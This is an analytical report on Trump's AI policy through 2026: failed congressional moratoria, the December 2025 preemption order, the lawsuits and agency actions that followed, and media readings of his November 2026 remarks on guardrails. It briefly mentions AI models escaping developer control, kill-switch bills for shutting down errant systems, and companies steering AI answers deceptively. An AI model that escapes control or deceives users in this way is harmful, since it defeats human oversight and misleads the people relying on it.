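Restricting one company also does little about a danger that several companies can create. If a model is too good at hacking to release, a rival's model with the same abilities is just as dangerous, and holding back the first one mainly helps the rival. The policy also depends on Trump's judgement, so it lasts only until his term ends in January 2029. His successor would inherit the powers he used against Anthropic without any rule about when to use them.

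## How Trump tried to stop states from regulating AI

Trump had opposed state AI laws for more than a year before he argued with Amodei about slowing down. In 2025 he backed two attempts by Republicans in Congress to suspend those laws, and, when both failed, he signed the December executive order. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its recommendations for a preemption bill. By November 2026 none of this had overridden a state law, although Colorado had rewritten one while the Justice Department was challenging it in court.

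### Two failed attempts in Congress

On 22 May 2025 the House passed Trump's main tax and spending bill with a ten-year moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws. It covered "automated decision systems" as well as AI models, so it would have applied to both hiring software and the most advanced chatbots. States could still have enforced general laws that treat AI like anything else. The clause created no federal duties for AI companies to replace the state ones.

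Republicans used a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, while most bills need 60 votes to get past debate. But everything in a budget bill has to be mainly about money, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas turned the House's ban into a condition on funding. States would have to suspend their AI rules to get a share of a new $500 million for AI infrastructure. The money was to go through the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme, or BEAD, which Congress had created in 2021 with $42 billion in grants. Critics feared that the wording put the older grants at risk too.

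Senator Blackburn objected to the moratorium because Tennessee had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She and Cruz agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt laws on child safety and performers' likenesses, as long as those laws did not burden AI too much. Cruz said Trump had called it a terrific agreement. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later, arguing that Congress should not stop states from protecting people until it had passed protections of its own. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

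The opposition was smaller than the vote count suggests, since Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium after the deal collapsed. But Republicans had 53 senators and needed no Democratic votes for this bill, and they evidently could not find 50 votes for the moratorium among themselves.

Three weeks after the vote, the White House's AI Action Plan kept the idea of using federal money as leverage, recommending that agencies consider a state's AI rules when they hand out AI-related funding. In November, Republican lawmakers were "again shopping language" to preempt state AI laws, according to StateScoop's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). They preferred to add it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, so members like to attach unrelated proposals that might not pass alone.

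Trump joined in on 18 November with a post demanding "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". He suggested putting it in the defence bill or passing it separately, and said it could also protect children. Members of both parties resisted again. Steve Scalise, the House Republican leader who had promoted the plan, conceded in early December that the defence bill was not the best place for it, and the final text left preemption out. Trump signed his executive order within days. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, an analysis from Georgetown University's CSET, describes the order as a follow-up to these failures in Congress.

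### The December 2025 order and the lawsuits

In the order, printed in full in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump complained that fifty sets of state rules are hard to comply with, particularly for start-ups, that some states force companies to build "ideological bias" into their models, and that some regulate business beyond their own borders. He wanted Congress to replace the state laws with a "minimally burdensome national standard", and presented the rest of the order as a way to hold the states back until it did.

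Trump started with lawsuits, giving the Attorney General 30 days to form an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws. She did so on 9 January 2026 in a memorandum to all Justice Department employees, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). This is the least controversial power in the order, because the federal government can ask a court to block a state law that it believes is unconstitutional, though it then has to win the case. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* stresses that companies' obligations would not change until a judge granted an injunction.

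Trump suggested two main legal arguments. The first is that a state law unconstitutionally interferes with commerce between states. Judges have inferred a limit on state laws from Congress's power over interstate commerce, but they apply it mostly to laws that favour local businesses. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all of the pork came from other states. California's SB 53 looks even safer, since many of the companies it regulates have their headquarters there. The second argument is that federal regulations already preempt the state law. Bullock doubted this in most cases.

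The Justice Department, which houses the task force, used neither argument in its first case. In 2024 Colorado passed the broadest state law on how businesses use AI to make decisions about jobs, housing, credit and insurance. It required companies to guard against "algorithmic discrimination", and it was the only state law that Trump criticised by name in the order. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it in April 2026, and the Justice Department asked to join the case later that month. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) quoted Sacks, then still Trump's AI adviser, saying that AI models should not have to alter truthful output to comply with diversity policies.

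The Justice Department argued in its announcement that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Colorado wanted companies to prevent unintended differences in how their products treated people of different races or sexes, such as hiring software turning down more women than men. The law also exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The department said the state was in effect making companies discriminate.

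That argument has little to do with a patchwork of state laws. If the department is right, the Colorado law would be unconstitutional even if all 50 states had the same law. A win in Colorado also would not help much against SB 53, which does not regulate discrimination.

The court never decided the question. xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's Democratic attorney general jointly asked for a pause because the legislature might change the law, and a judge agreed, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reported. The order gave xAI 28 days to renew its challenge after Colorado wrote regulations or passed a new law, according to HR Dive (2026). On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law.

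The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and mainly concerns disclosure. According to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, companies must disclose when an automated system helps make an important decision, explain a refusal within 30 days, and offer human review where commercially reasonable. Individuals cannot sue under the law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

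Trump can reasonably count Colorado as a partial success, but it is unclear how much he contributed. Businesses had been fighting the 2024 law since before he returned to office, and the legislature had already delayed it. Polis had signed it with reservations and said he hoped for a cohesive federal approach.

Next, in August, the Justice Department filed in support of xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on "nudification", the use of AI to make fake nude pictures of real people. A federal judge was considering an injunction when Constantin (2026) reported the filing on 20 August in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. Trump's allies often say that preemption would spare laws against this sort of abuse, but his exception for child safety applied only to the bill he wanted from Congress. The order has no such exception for the lawsuits.

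At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) still listed a court ruling on the task force's work as something to watch for.

### The list that other agencies were waiting for

Trump also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list was to include laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs and laws that make developers disclose information in a way that violates the First Amendment. The second category could threaten SB 53, because SB 53 mainly requires disclosures. Commerce was to rely on its general authority to study and advise on communications policy, so the list would be an opinion that states could ignore.

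The list mattered because other parts of Trump's order depended on it. States on the list were to lose access to some broadband money, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to act within 90 days of the list's publication. But the deadline of 11 March passed without a list, and Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported six weeks later that it had still not appeared. Broadband Breakfast's 29 November account of the year's preemption efforts mentions no such list.

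The order's largest financial threat was to states' broadband funding. The first round of BEAD grants cost much less than planned, leaving roughly $21 billion for other uses, such as mapping and helping people get online. Trump told the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for this money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

The administration may have little power to attach AI conditions to broadband grants. The Constitution gives the power to spend to Congress, and an agency can add conditions to a grant only if the law that created the grant allows them. The Supreme Court also expects conditions to be clear in advance and related to the grant's purpose. Trump evidently foresaw this objection, because he told the Commerce Department to explain how a patchwork of AI laws would undermine the broadband programme. Arielle Roth, who runs the programme,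 spoke of a "symbiotic relationship" between broadband and AI at a House hearing in June. Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, answered that Congress "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI". She was also co-sponsoring a bill to repeal Trump's order, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026).

Roth told Matsui that her agency had made "no final decision". In late September, it had still issued no notice about AI laws. Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026) describes senators from both parties complaining at that time about the wait for the money. Commerce had missed several deadlines for telling states how they could spend it, and states with no AI laws were waiting along with California. Roth's agency gave other reasons for the delay, so the AI condition may not have caused it.

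California's reaction to a similar condition, unrelated to AI, suggests that the threat might not have worked anyway. On 3 November the state accepted $1.4 billion from the first round of broadband grants. The grant terms forbid states to enforce net neutrality rules, which require internet providers to treat all websites and apps equally, but California said it would stand by its net neutrality law (Johnson, 2026, *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*, CalMatters).

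### The FCC and the FTC

Trump's order came closest to a federal guardrail in asking the FCC to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The standard could have made part of SB 53 a national rule, though it might also have been much weaker. The FCC regulates communications such as telephone service and broadcasting, and it is doubtful that Congress gave it any power over how companies develop AI models. The question of its authority did not come up, because the FCC's 90 days were to start only when Commerce published its list.

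The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) got further. Trump told it to explain when the federal ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices preempts state laws. It missed its March deadline, then voted 2–0 on 1 July to publish a draft. Arnold & Porter (2026) explained that, under the draft, a company may be acting deceptively if it steers its AI's answers towards an undisclosed goal, such as a political one, when users expect something else. If a state law forces a company to do this, the company cannot obey both the state and the FTC, so federal law should prevail.

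The reasoning is valid if a state orders companies to deceive their customers, but Colorado's 2024 law, the FTC's example, never plainly did so. A lender that corrects a model for bias might be making it more accurate, and can tell its customers about the correction either way. The example was also out of date, since Polis had signed the law's replacement seven weeks before the vote.

The digital rights group EFF (2026) told the FTC that it could not preempt state AI laws that Congress had not displaced. It also objected that the plan would violate the First Amendment by letting a federal agency judge which AI answers are accurate enough. EPIC also denied that the FTC had the authority. A policy statement is weaker than a regulation because it tells companies how an agency reads the law and leaves the courts free to disagree. In late November the statement was still a proposal.

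### Whether the states were deterred

States passed 145 AI laws in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to figures from the tracking firm MultiState in S&P Global's report on the order. States continued to pass AI laws in 2026, and 29 had done so by the middle of the year, according to Tech Policy Press (2026). It concluded that federal pressure might have reduced the number of states passing such laws but had not dramatically reduced the number of laws.

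Some of that pressure was informal. The White House called legislators in Republican states to get them to change AI bills it disliked, an approach Axios compared to whack-a-mole. The calls may have worked better than the order, because Republican legislators have more to fear from angering the president than from an unpublished list. They were very unlikely to have worked in a Democratic state like California.

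The content of the laws changed too. In *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, Levy (2026) reported for the Associated Press that legislators had retreated from broad bills, such as those holding developers responsible for bias, and were writing narrower ones on chatbots for children, AI at work and preventing catastrophes. He attributed the retreat to governors who had vetoed or blocked the broad bills as too hard on the industry, so Trump was at most one of several reasons for it.

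### What the White House asked Congress for in March 2026

The order's last major task was for Sacks and Kratsios to write a recommendation for a federal law. Trump's power to order this was not in dispute, since the Constitution tells presidents to recommend measures to Congress. He told them not to propose overriding lawful state rules on child protection, data centres (apart from general permitting reforms) or the state's own use of AI.

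The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published on 20 March 2026, asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". States would be barred from regulating AI development, unduly burdening the use of AI for anything people may lawfully do without it, or punishing developers when someone else breaks the law with their models. States could still apply general laws, such as those on fraud and consumer protection, to AI, and decide where data centres may be built.

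The White House paired preemption with some federal duties on companies. AI services that minors are likely to use would have to check ages in a "commercially reasonable" way, and a parent's confirmation could be enough. They would also need features to reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. The White House also called on Congress to give parents tools to control privacy settings and screen time, and to consider protecting people from unauthorised AI copies of their voice or appearance.

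The White House proposed almost nothing comparable for catastrophic risk. It wanted national security agencies to have the expertise to understand frontier models and plan for the dangers, partly by consulting the developers. It did not ask for compulsory testing, incident reports or outside audits. It also told Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI".

Trump's policy therefore already combined preemption with some guardrails more than seven months before his "60 Minutes" remarks. For parents in California, federal rules on chatbots might have replaced some state ones. The policy would also have ended SB 53's incident reports, which matter to people worried about a model escaping its developer's control, though some officials would have been better informed.

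Even the promise on children was narrower than it first appeared. Trump's order had exempted lawful state AI laws "relating to" child safety. The White House's recommendations protect states' "generally applicable" child protection laws, such as bans on child sexual abuse material. A state child safety law written specifically for AI chatbots would be safe under the order's wording but perhaps not under the recommendations.

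The recommendations were not legally binding, as Holland & Knight (2026) noted. According to Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026), it would be "incredibly hard" for Congress to pass anything like them, even with Republicans controlling both houses, because the disagreements did not follow party lines.

### The case for preemption

Supporters of preemption argue that a company should not need 50 compliance departments. *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, calls the state laws "confusing, contradictory, and costly" and recommends replacing them with a federal law that imposes few binding duties.

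California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are a good test of this argument because both address the safety of frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, shortly after Trump's order, and it takes effect in January 2027. Both laws mostly require disclosure. New York requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

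The two laws differ, but they don't contradict each other. A developer can meet both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. Hochul also had the New York bill reworked to resemble California's more closely, so the rules in the two largest states to regulate frontier AI were converging. SB 53 also lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard, if one ever exists.

The claim about start-ups is even weaker here, because both laws put their heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. A small company that builds an app on somebody else's model has nothing to report under either law. The argument is stronger against laws like Colorado's, which apply to ordinary businesses. A medium-sized firm that uses the same hiring software in a dozen states could have to write a dozen different notices to applicants, with far fewer lawyers than a company like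 OpenAI has.

A stronger argument for preempting the frontier laws would apply even if they cost little to follow. A developer usually releases one model for the whole country, so the strictest large state can end up setting the rules for everyone, including people in other states who did not elect its legislature. The White House made a related point in March when it called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. A federal agency can also compare an incident report with classified intelligence, which California's Office of Emergency Services generally can't.

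These are good reasons to have federal rules on frontier AI, but less convincing reasons to remove state rules before federal ones exist. Even if reports about escaped models should go to Washington, the March recommendations would not have required developers to send them.

### The case against

This gap is the opponents' main complaint. The 2025 moratorium would have suspended state laws for ten years without replacing them, and ChatGPT was less than three years old when the Senate voted on the moratorium. States have long had the main responsibility for protecting their residents' health and safety, and opponents see no reason for them to give it up just because Congress has been slow.

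Congress has sometimes left such a gap deliberately. When it deregulated airlines in 1978, it phased out federal control of fares and barred states from regulating them, so that competition would set prices. Preempting state rules without replacing them is a coherent policy for someone who thinks an industry needs few special rules, but it makes sense only if that person is right. An airline that charges too much loses passengers to its rivals, but a company that loses control of a dangerous model may harm people who were never its customers.

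It is difficult to judge preemption without deciding how strict AI rules should be. A supporter of strong guardrails could accept losing SB 53 in exchange for a better federal law, but oppose losing it if no federal law replaced it. Someone who wants weak guardrails might support preemption in 2025 and oppose it under a Congress that plans to regulate heavily.

Trump, Cruz and Scalise generally wanted preemption with few federal duties. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, and 40 state attorneys general from both parties opposed the moratorium. Ron DeSantis of Florida also resisted Trump's order. Texas, a business-friendly state, has had its own AI law since January 2026.

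Blackburn and three Democrats were open to a national standard, but they wanted it to impose duties on AI companies. After blocking the moratorium, Blackburn wrote her own preemption bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which included many such duties. Lori Trahan and two other Democrats who sponsored the FRONTIER Act with her accepted preemption in exchange for federal rules on frontier AI.

### Attempts at a trade

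By June 2026 the White House and members of Congress were discussing a deal to preempt some state AI laws in exchange for support on child online safety legislation, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026). They had no agreement or text by 12 June. That day a coalition of states sent OpenAI a subpoena, using enforcement powers that states might lose under a badly written deal.

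Eight days earlier, Trahan and Jay Obernolte had published their draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years while federal rules took over (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, Nextgov, 2026). Roll Call (2026) reported that Trahan had already faced "significant pushback" over the preemption clause, and the draft soon drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. Still, the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called it the best chance yet for significant federal action.

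The two sponsors narrowed the clause considerably when they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The new version has no time limit, but it covers only certain duties on developers. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, so most of Colorado's replacement law would probably survive, unlike the core of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

On 19 November, eleven days after Trump's interview, Trahan proposed narrowing preemption again. She called for "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones standing, Broadband Breakfast reported. The federal law would probably still override SB 53, since SB 53 requires no outside audit. But states could go further than Congress, so developers could again face different rules in different states. That would lose much of the uniformity Trump had wanted from preemption.

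## How the media read the remarks, and whether they show a change

Most of the outlets that wrote about the AI part of the interview led with the jail threat. Reuters led with guardrails but wasn't sure how much Trump meant by them, and CBS News, which conducted the interview, put AI well down in its coverage. None of these outlets called the remarks a reversal in their headlines, which seems right because Trump had told CNBC much the same thing in July.

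### What each outlet led with

CBS News published *10 takeaways from Trump's 60 Minutes interview* (2026), co-written by Douthat, on the evening of the broadcast. Its headline mentions the midterms and immigration, and the article opens with the economy, the Iran war and Trump's admission of "bad messaging". CBS News also listed AI last among the interview's subjects above the transcript. AI was competing for coverage with other major political news. Republicans had just lost more than 40 House seats and at least seven Senate seats, and Trump announced soon after the interview that Stephen Miller would replace Susie Wiles as White House chief of staff.

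Eight weeks earlier, CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) had reported that he "threw cold water" on the momentum for guardrails. A reversal would have been newsworthy, but the network's editors chose other headlines in November. This suggests that they didn't hear a reversal, though an election defeat of that size might have kept AI out of the headlines anyway.

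Reuters gave the remark the most prominence, with a headline that Trump "signals openness to guardrails", but cautioned in its last sentence that it "remains unclear at what level" he would accept safeguards. Reuters presumably meant how strict the safeguards would be, but "level" could also mean the level of government, which Trump had left unclear too.

Reuters contrasted Trump's new openness to guardrails with his earlier preference for letting technology companies police themselves over "sweeping government restrictions". The contrast is accurate, but it makes the shift look larger than it was. At least twice before the election, Trump had more or less rejected sweeping restrictions while accepting modest ones.

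Gizmodo, EconoTimes, IBTimes UK and the financial blog ZeroHedge all led with the phone call in which Trump's administration supposedly told an executive to get ready for jail. The first three avoided vouching for the story by attributing it to Trump in their headlines, with "claims", "says" and "recounts". Someone who read only about the call would conclude that Trump already uses his existing powers to police AI companies, rather roughly, while a reader of Reuters alone would conclude that he might accept new rules. Both are fair accounts of part of the interview.

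Newsweek covered the subject eleven days after the broadcast, in connection with bills that would require a "kill switch", a way to shut down an AI system that goes wrong. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, recalled that Trump had promised before the midterms to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. Giella thought Trump "might have to reconsider" that strategy, especially on AI, where both parties had sponsored bills. This forecast is about how Trump would deal with Congress and does not depend on what he told Douthat about guardrails.

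The article also quoted Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI. He said voters had rejected "Big Tech", and cited the group's own poll, in which 81% wanted candidates who support AI safety. It's easy to support safety in a poll that doesn't mention any trade-offs, so this result is weak evidence of what voters would accept in a law. Giella also mentioned that the Senate had blocked a Republican's shutdown bill in September, so even if Trump had become more open to federal rules, other obstacles would have remained.

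The election result gave writers on AI policy more to analyze than Trump's one sentence on television. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, a Lawfare article, Smith, Lisa Klaassen and Kate Klonick (2026) argued that the midterms would not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Their focus on the election is sensible because the new majorities will decide which bills get a hearing, whatever Trump meant on 8 November.

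### Coverage abroad

Outlets outside the United States seem to have covered the guardrails remark mainly by reprinting Reuters. The Bangladeshi news site bdnews24, for instance, ran the agency's report under a Reuters byline on 9 November. The reprint shows that editors in Dhaka thought the story worth running, but it isn't a second, independent judgement that Trump had become more open to rules.

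IBTimes UK wrote its own article, but about the jail story. Original comment from Europe, China or India on the guardrails remark is hard to find. This isn't very surprising, since Trump spent only a few sentences on guardrails in an interview mostly about a lost election and a war, and he announced no policy that a foreign government would need to respond to.

Foreign media did cover other things Trump said about AI that week. By 6 November, the day Douthat interviewed him, Trump had posted that he was 100% in favour of super intelligence and would work with the many states that wanted to get rich from it, as the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported in *Трамп заявил, что полностью поддерживает развитие "сверхинтеллекта" в США* (2026). He compared the technology to gold and wrote that only foolish leaders would refuse the wealth it brings. The agency's readers would have learned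 of Trump's enthusiasm, but not necessarily of his tolerance for guardrails. The two don't conflict, but both are relevant to judging his mood after the election.

### Did the election change his mind?

The argument that it did has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Before the election, Trump opposed AI guardrails.
2. After the election, he accepted them.
3. The Democrats' victory is the best explanation for the difference.
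4. Therefore the election changed his position.

Neither Reuters nor Giella made the whole argument. Reuters came closest to the first two premises when it compared Trump's latest comments with his earlier ones, but it didn't name the election as the cause. Giella suggested that the election would push him to reconsider, but she was writing about what he might do next.

Trump had already called for some AI guardrails before November. "You need some guardrails, but you want to do as little as possible," he told CNBC in a White House interview on 2 July, according to Subramanian's Bloomberg report, *Trump says he wants AI guardrails, but ‘as little as possible’*. He was already worried that burdensome rules would hamper American companies competing with China. In March his White House had asked Congress for some duties to protect children, and in June he had invited developers to have their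 models tested. Senior officials had also reportedly discussed taking government stakes in the biggest AI companies, according to *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, a June newsletter from Transformer.

The premise is true only if "before the election" means 14 September, when Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. His November remarks were certainly milder than that. Boak had reported him dismissing new guardrails as part of a "SICK conspiracy", and he used no such language with Douthat. But 14 September was his most hostile day, so almost any later remark would look like a change of position by comparison.

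The second premise is true in a weak sense. "I don't mind guardrails" is, if anything, less favourable than "you need some guardrails", because tolerating a rule is weaker than thinking it necessary. But the limit he put on guardrails in November was looser, since a rule could be much stricter than the minimum without leaving the United States in "a deep second position". Because this was a spoken answer, I would not conclude from either difference that his policy had changed.

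The timing supports the third premise. Within days of losing Congress, Trump went from promising to be "Mr. Veto" to saying he was open to working with Democrats. But he had been under pressure for months, some of it from his own side. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) cited a poll in May in which 87% of respondents wanted the government to be able to block AI models that threaten national security. Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, told the magazine that the stereotype of Republicans opposing regulation was wrong.

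If Trump changed his position, late September is also a better date for the change than November. On 29 September, five weeks before election day and fifteen days after the "only guardrail" post, he signed the accord with the heads of the AI companies. It provides for internal and external reviews of their technology, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report. The reviews are voluntary, but Trump would have had no use for them if he believed that he was the only guardrail.

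Market pressure may have pushed him the other way. Smith and her co-authors put the sell-off in technology shares in the days after the midterms at $2.5 trillion. Trump had a good reason to reassure investors that week, which might explain the post about gold. The sell-off also makes his tolerance of guardrails slightly more notable, since he could easily have told Douthat that AI companies needed no new rules.

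### Did he repeat himself?

On this reading, nothing had changed, because Trump had already accepted some guardrails and his November remark meant the same thing. The best evidence comes from reports written before the interview. Duster's headline on 13 September described him as "not against some guardrails", which would have been just as accurate on 9 November.

Trump's remarks in July, on 13 September and in November were similar in substance as well as wording. Each time, he accepted guardrails in general but worried about losing ground to China. PBS News noted in September that he gave no specifics, and Reuters found none eight weeks later. It is reasonable to treat this as his standard answer, since he gave nearly the same one three times in about four months.

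Headlines can hide part of Trump's answer, because it has two halves and an editor can lead with either. Bloomberg's headline on the CNBC interview began with Trump wanting guardrails. Political Wire quoted the same Bloomberg story under the headline *Trump Wants as Few AI Guardrails as Possible* (Goddard, 2026). If Reuters had led with the "deep second position" in November, the same interview would have made Trump look like a sceptic of regulation again.

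Journalists had announced a turn towards AI safety before. In May, Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* argued that a growing number of officials shared fears that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, once dismissed. The Week's *AI*, a June round-up of commentary, was subtitled "The White House's policy pivot", though one commentator it quoted doubted that the United States under Trump would ever lead on regulating AI. That doubt was justified, since three months later Trump was calling the warnings a hoax.

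Two things fit this reading less well. On 14 September, Trump contradicted his standard answer a day after giving it. He had also wavered in May, when Fortune reported that technology billionaires had talked him out of signing an AI order. Eleven days after that report, he signed the June order, in which every step was voluntary. If he was repeating himself in November, he was repeating one of two positions that he moves between, and he may not keep to the milder one.

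The other possible change is Trump's offer to work with Democrats. Neither the CNBC answer nor the one in Ireland, as these outlets reported them, included such an offer, and "Mr. Veto" suggested the opposite. The offer is the part of the interview most likely to be new, but it concerns whom Trump would bargain with, and what he wants may be unchanged.

### Was it an opening bid?

Trump may have been thinking about the coming negotiations, since from January he can get an AI law only with Democratic votes. A friendly but vague remark invites Democrats to talk without committing him to anything. On this reading, it was an opening offer that he could improve or withdraw later.

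No one prominent seems to have defended this reading in print, although Reuters' cautious coverage doesn't rule it out. It is attractive because it explains why the remarks were both friendly and vague, and because Trump plainly wants preemption but can't get it alone. Republicans failed twice in 2025 to pass it, and by June 2026 the White House was discussing accepting child safety rules in exchange for preemption.

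That last fact also weakens the argument. Trump already needed Democrats before the election, because Republicans had too few senators to pass most bills alone. The midterms increased that need and gave Democrats control of the agenda. A bid in November would have continued the June talks, with Trump in a weaker position.

The claim that the remark committed him to nothing is much easier to defend, because he named no bill and could cite his condition about China to oppose almost any bill.

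But Trump may have made a noncommittal remark without meaning it as a bid. A bid usually hints at what the speaker wants in return, and Trump isn't reported to have asked for preemption or anything else. He was also answering a question from Douthat about China, which would be an odd way to open negotiations with Congress. He might just have given an agreeable answer to an interviewer who was worried about AI. The remark would need some follow-up from the White House before it could reasonably be called strategy.

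### What Trump and his officials did next

Trump doesn't appear to have endorsed any AI bill in the four weeks after the broadcast. This counts against the idea that he had changed his mind, and somewhat against the idea of a bid, though four weeks is a short time and the new Congress had not yet met.

Trump's officials had an obvious opportunity to ask for new rules in mid-November, when a series of outages hit Microsoft, CNN and the Federal Aviation Administration and some people feared that AI-assisted attacks were to blame. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said officials had investigated and found neither a cyberattack nor a coordinated operation by another country. Giella reported that Vance told Fox News "we don't see a crisis coming down" but that the government had to "be prepared for everything". Both men reassured the public, much as Trump had when he told Douthat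 that the risk could be managed.

It would be unfair to read too much into this. If the outages really were unrelated accidents, they were a poor argument for AI legislation, and even an administration that had come to favor guardrails might have said the same things.

The best evidence for a real change is the agreement with Xi on "joint guardrails" that Trump announced on 20 November. He was describing something he had done, with no interviewer pressing him about risk. His use of the word "guardrails" also suggests that he no longer associated it with his opponents' complaints.

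But the agreement doesn't show that Trump wanted stricter rules for American companies. The only detail his Treasury secretary gave was about military decisions, and it limited governments rather than companies. An agreement with Xi also needs no Democratic votes, so it isn't evidence of a bargain with Democrats at home. The agreement is consistent with the view that Trump was repeating his earlier position, because he had always objected to limits that slowed only one side.

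The change of chief of staff might matter more in practice, since the person in that job usually has a large say in what a president offers Congress. But Miller is known mainly for immigration policy, and there is little basis for guessing what he would do about AI.

### Whether accepting guardrails means giving up preemption

Trump could accept every guardrail on the Democrats' list and still insist that only the federal government impose them. His remark is compatible with imposing federal duties or not, and in either case with or without preempting state rules.

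| Combination | Example | Does "I don't mind guardrails" rule it out? | Fit with Trump's earlier policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal duties with preemption | The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 | No | Good in outline, but he had asked for much lighter duties |
| Federal duties without preemption | The Take It Down Act of 2025 | No | Poor for AI developers, although he signed this act |
| Preemption alone | The moratorium of 2025 | No | Good in 2025, less so after March 2026 |
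| Neither | The situation in November 2026 | No | Good on federal duties, poor on state laws |

If Trump doesn't mind guardrails, he won't reject a bill just because it contains some, but he has said nothing about a bill that contains none. If he meant that he wanted guardrails, that would rule out preemption alone, and it would also rule out leaving things as they were, unless state laws or voluntary agreements were enough for him. He would still have to choose between federal duties with preemption and without it.

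**Federal duties with preemption** would be the most natural continuation of his policy. The White House had recommended this combination in March, with duties mainly to protect children. NYU Stern's *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump’s AI Plan* objected that no regulator would set mandatory guardrails for general-purpose models, so help with bioweapons and autonomous hacking would be covered only by standards that companies could drop at will. The June draft went much further. It would have required audits twice a year of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind while freezing state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group still complained that the draft did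 too little about the dangers of advanced AI. If Trump signed a law like this, he would have changed his position on how strict AI rules should be, but not on who should make them.

**Federal duties without preemption** would be a larger departure, because companies would have to follow federal rules as well as state laws like SB 53. But Trump has not always demanded preemption. In May 2025 he signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The act has no clause displacing state laws against the same abuse. It is a limited guide to what he would do about frontier AI, because it places no duties on AI model developers as such and his wife had campaigned for it.

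In the summer of 2025, Trump supported preemption alone. He could return to that position without contradicting what he told Douthat, so the remark settles little. Having just spoken favorably of guardrails, he might be politically embarrassed to sign a law that removed the existing ones and added none, but he contradicted himself more directly than that between 13 and 14 September.

**Neither federal duties nor preemption** roughly describes the situation when Trump spoke. Developers faced few binding federal rules on AI safety, and Levy reported in June that states were still passing laws six months after Trump had warned them not to. Trump disliked the state laws but could tolerate having few federal rules, since his voluntary testing scheme and the September accord count as guardrails in his loose sense of the word.

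His condition about China is a better clue to his view of preemption than the word "guardrails". When he called for one federal standard in November 2025, he warned that China would otherwise easily catch up with the United States. If he still believed that, he would think a patchwork of state laws could put the country in second place, and he would want preemption in return for any federal duties.

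However, the condition doesn't strictly require preemption. The total burden of the rules is what would slow a company down, whoever writes them. A light federal reporting duty on top of California's SB 53 might take a developer less time than two federal audits a year with every state law removed. A president who cared only about the race with China would compare the two and might sometimes prefer to leave SB 53 in place.

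Nothing Trump did around the time of the interview suggests that he had given up on preemption. In late November the FTC's proposal to override some state laws was still pending, and the Justice Department's task force for suing states was still in place. His post about working with states that want to get rich from super intelligence presumably referred to states hosting data centres and other investment. He had never objected to that, only to states that also wanted to regulate the companies, so the post doesn't necessarily signal a truce.

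## What the remarks meant for AI legislation in Congress

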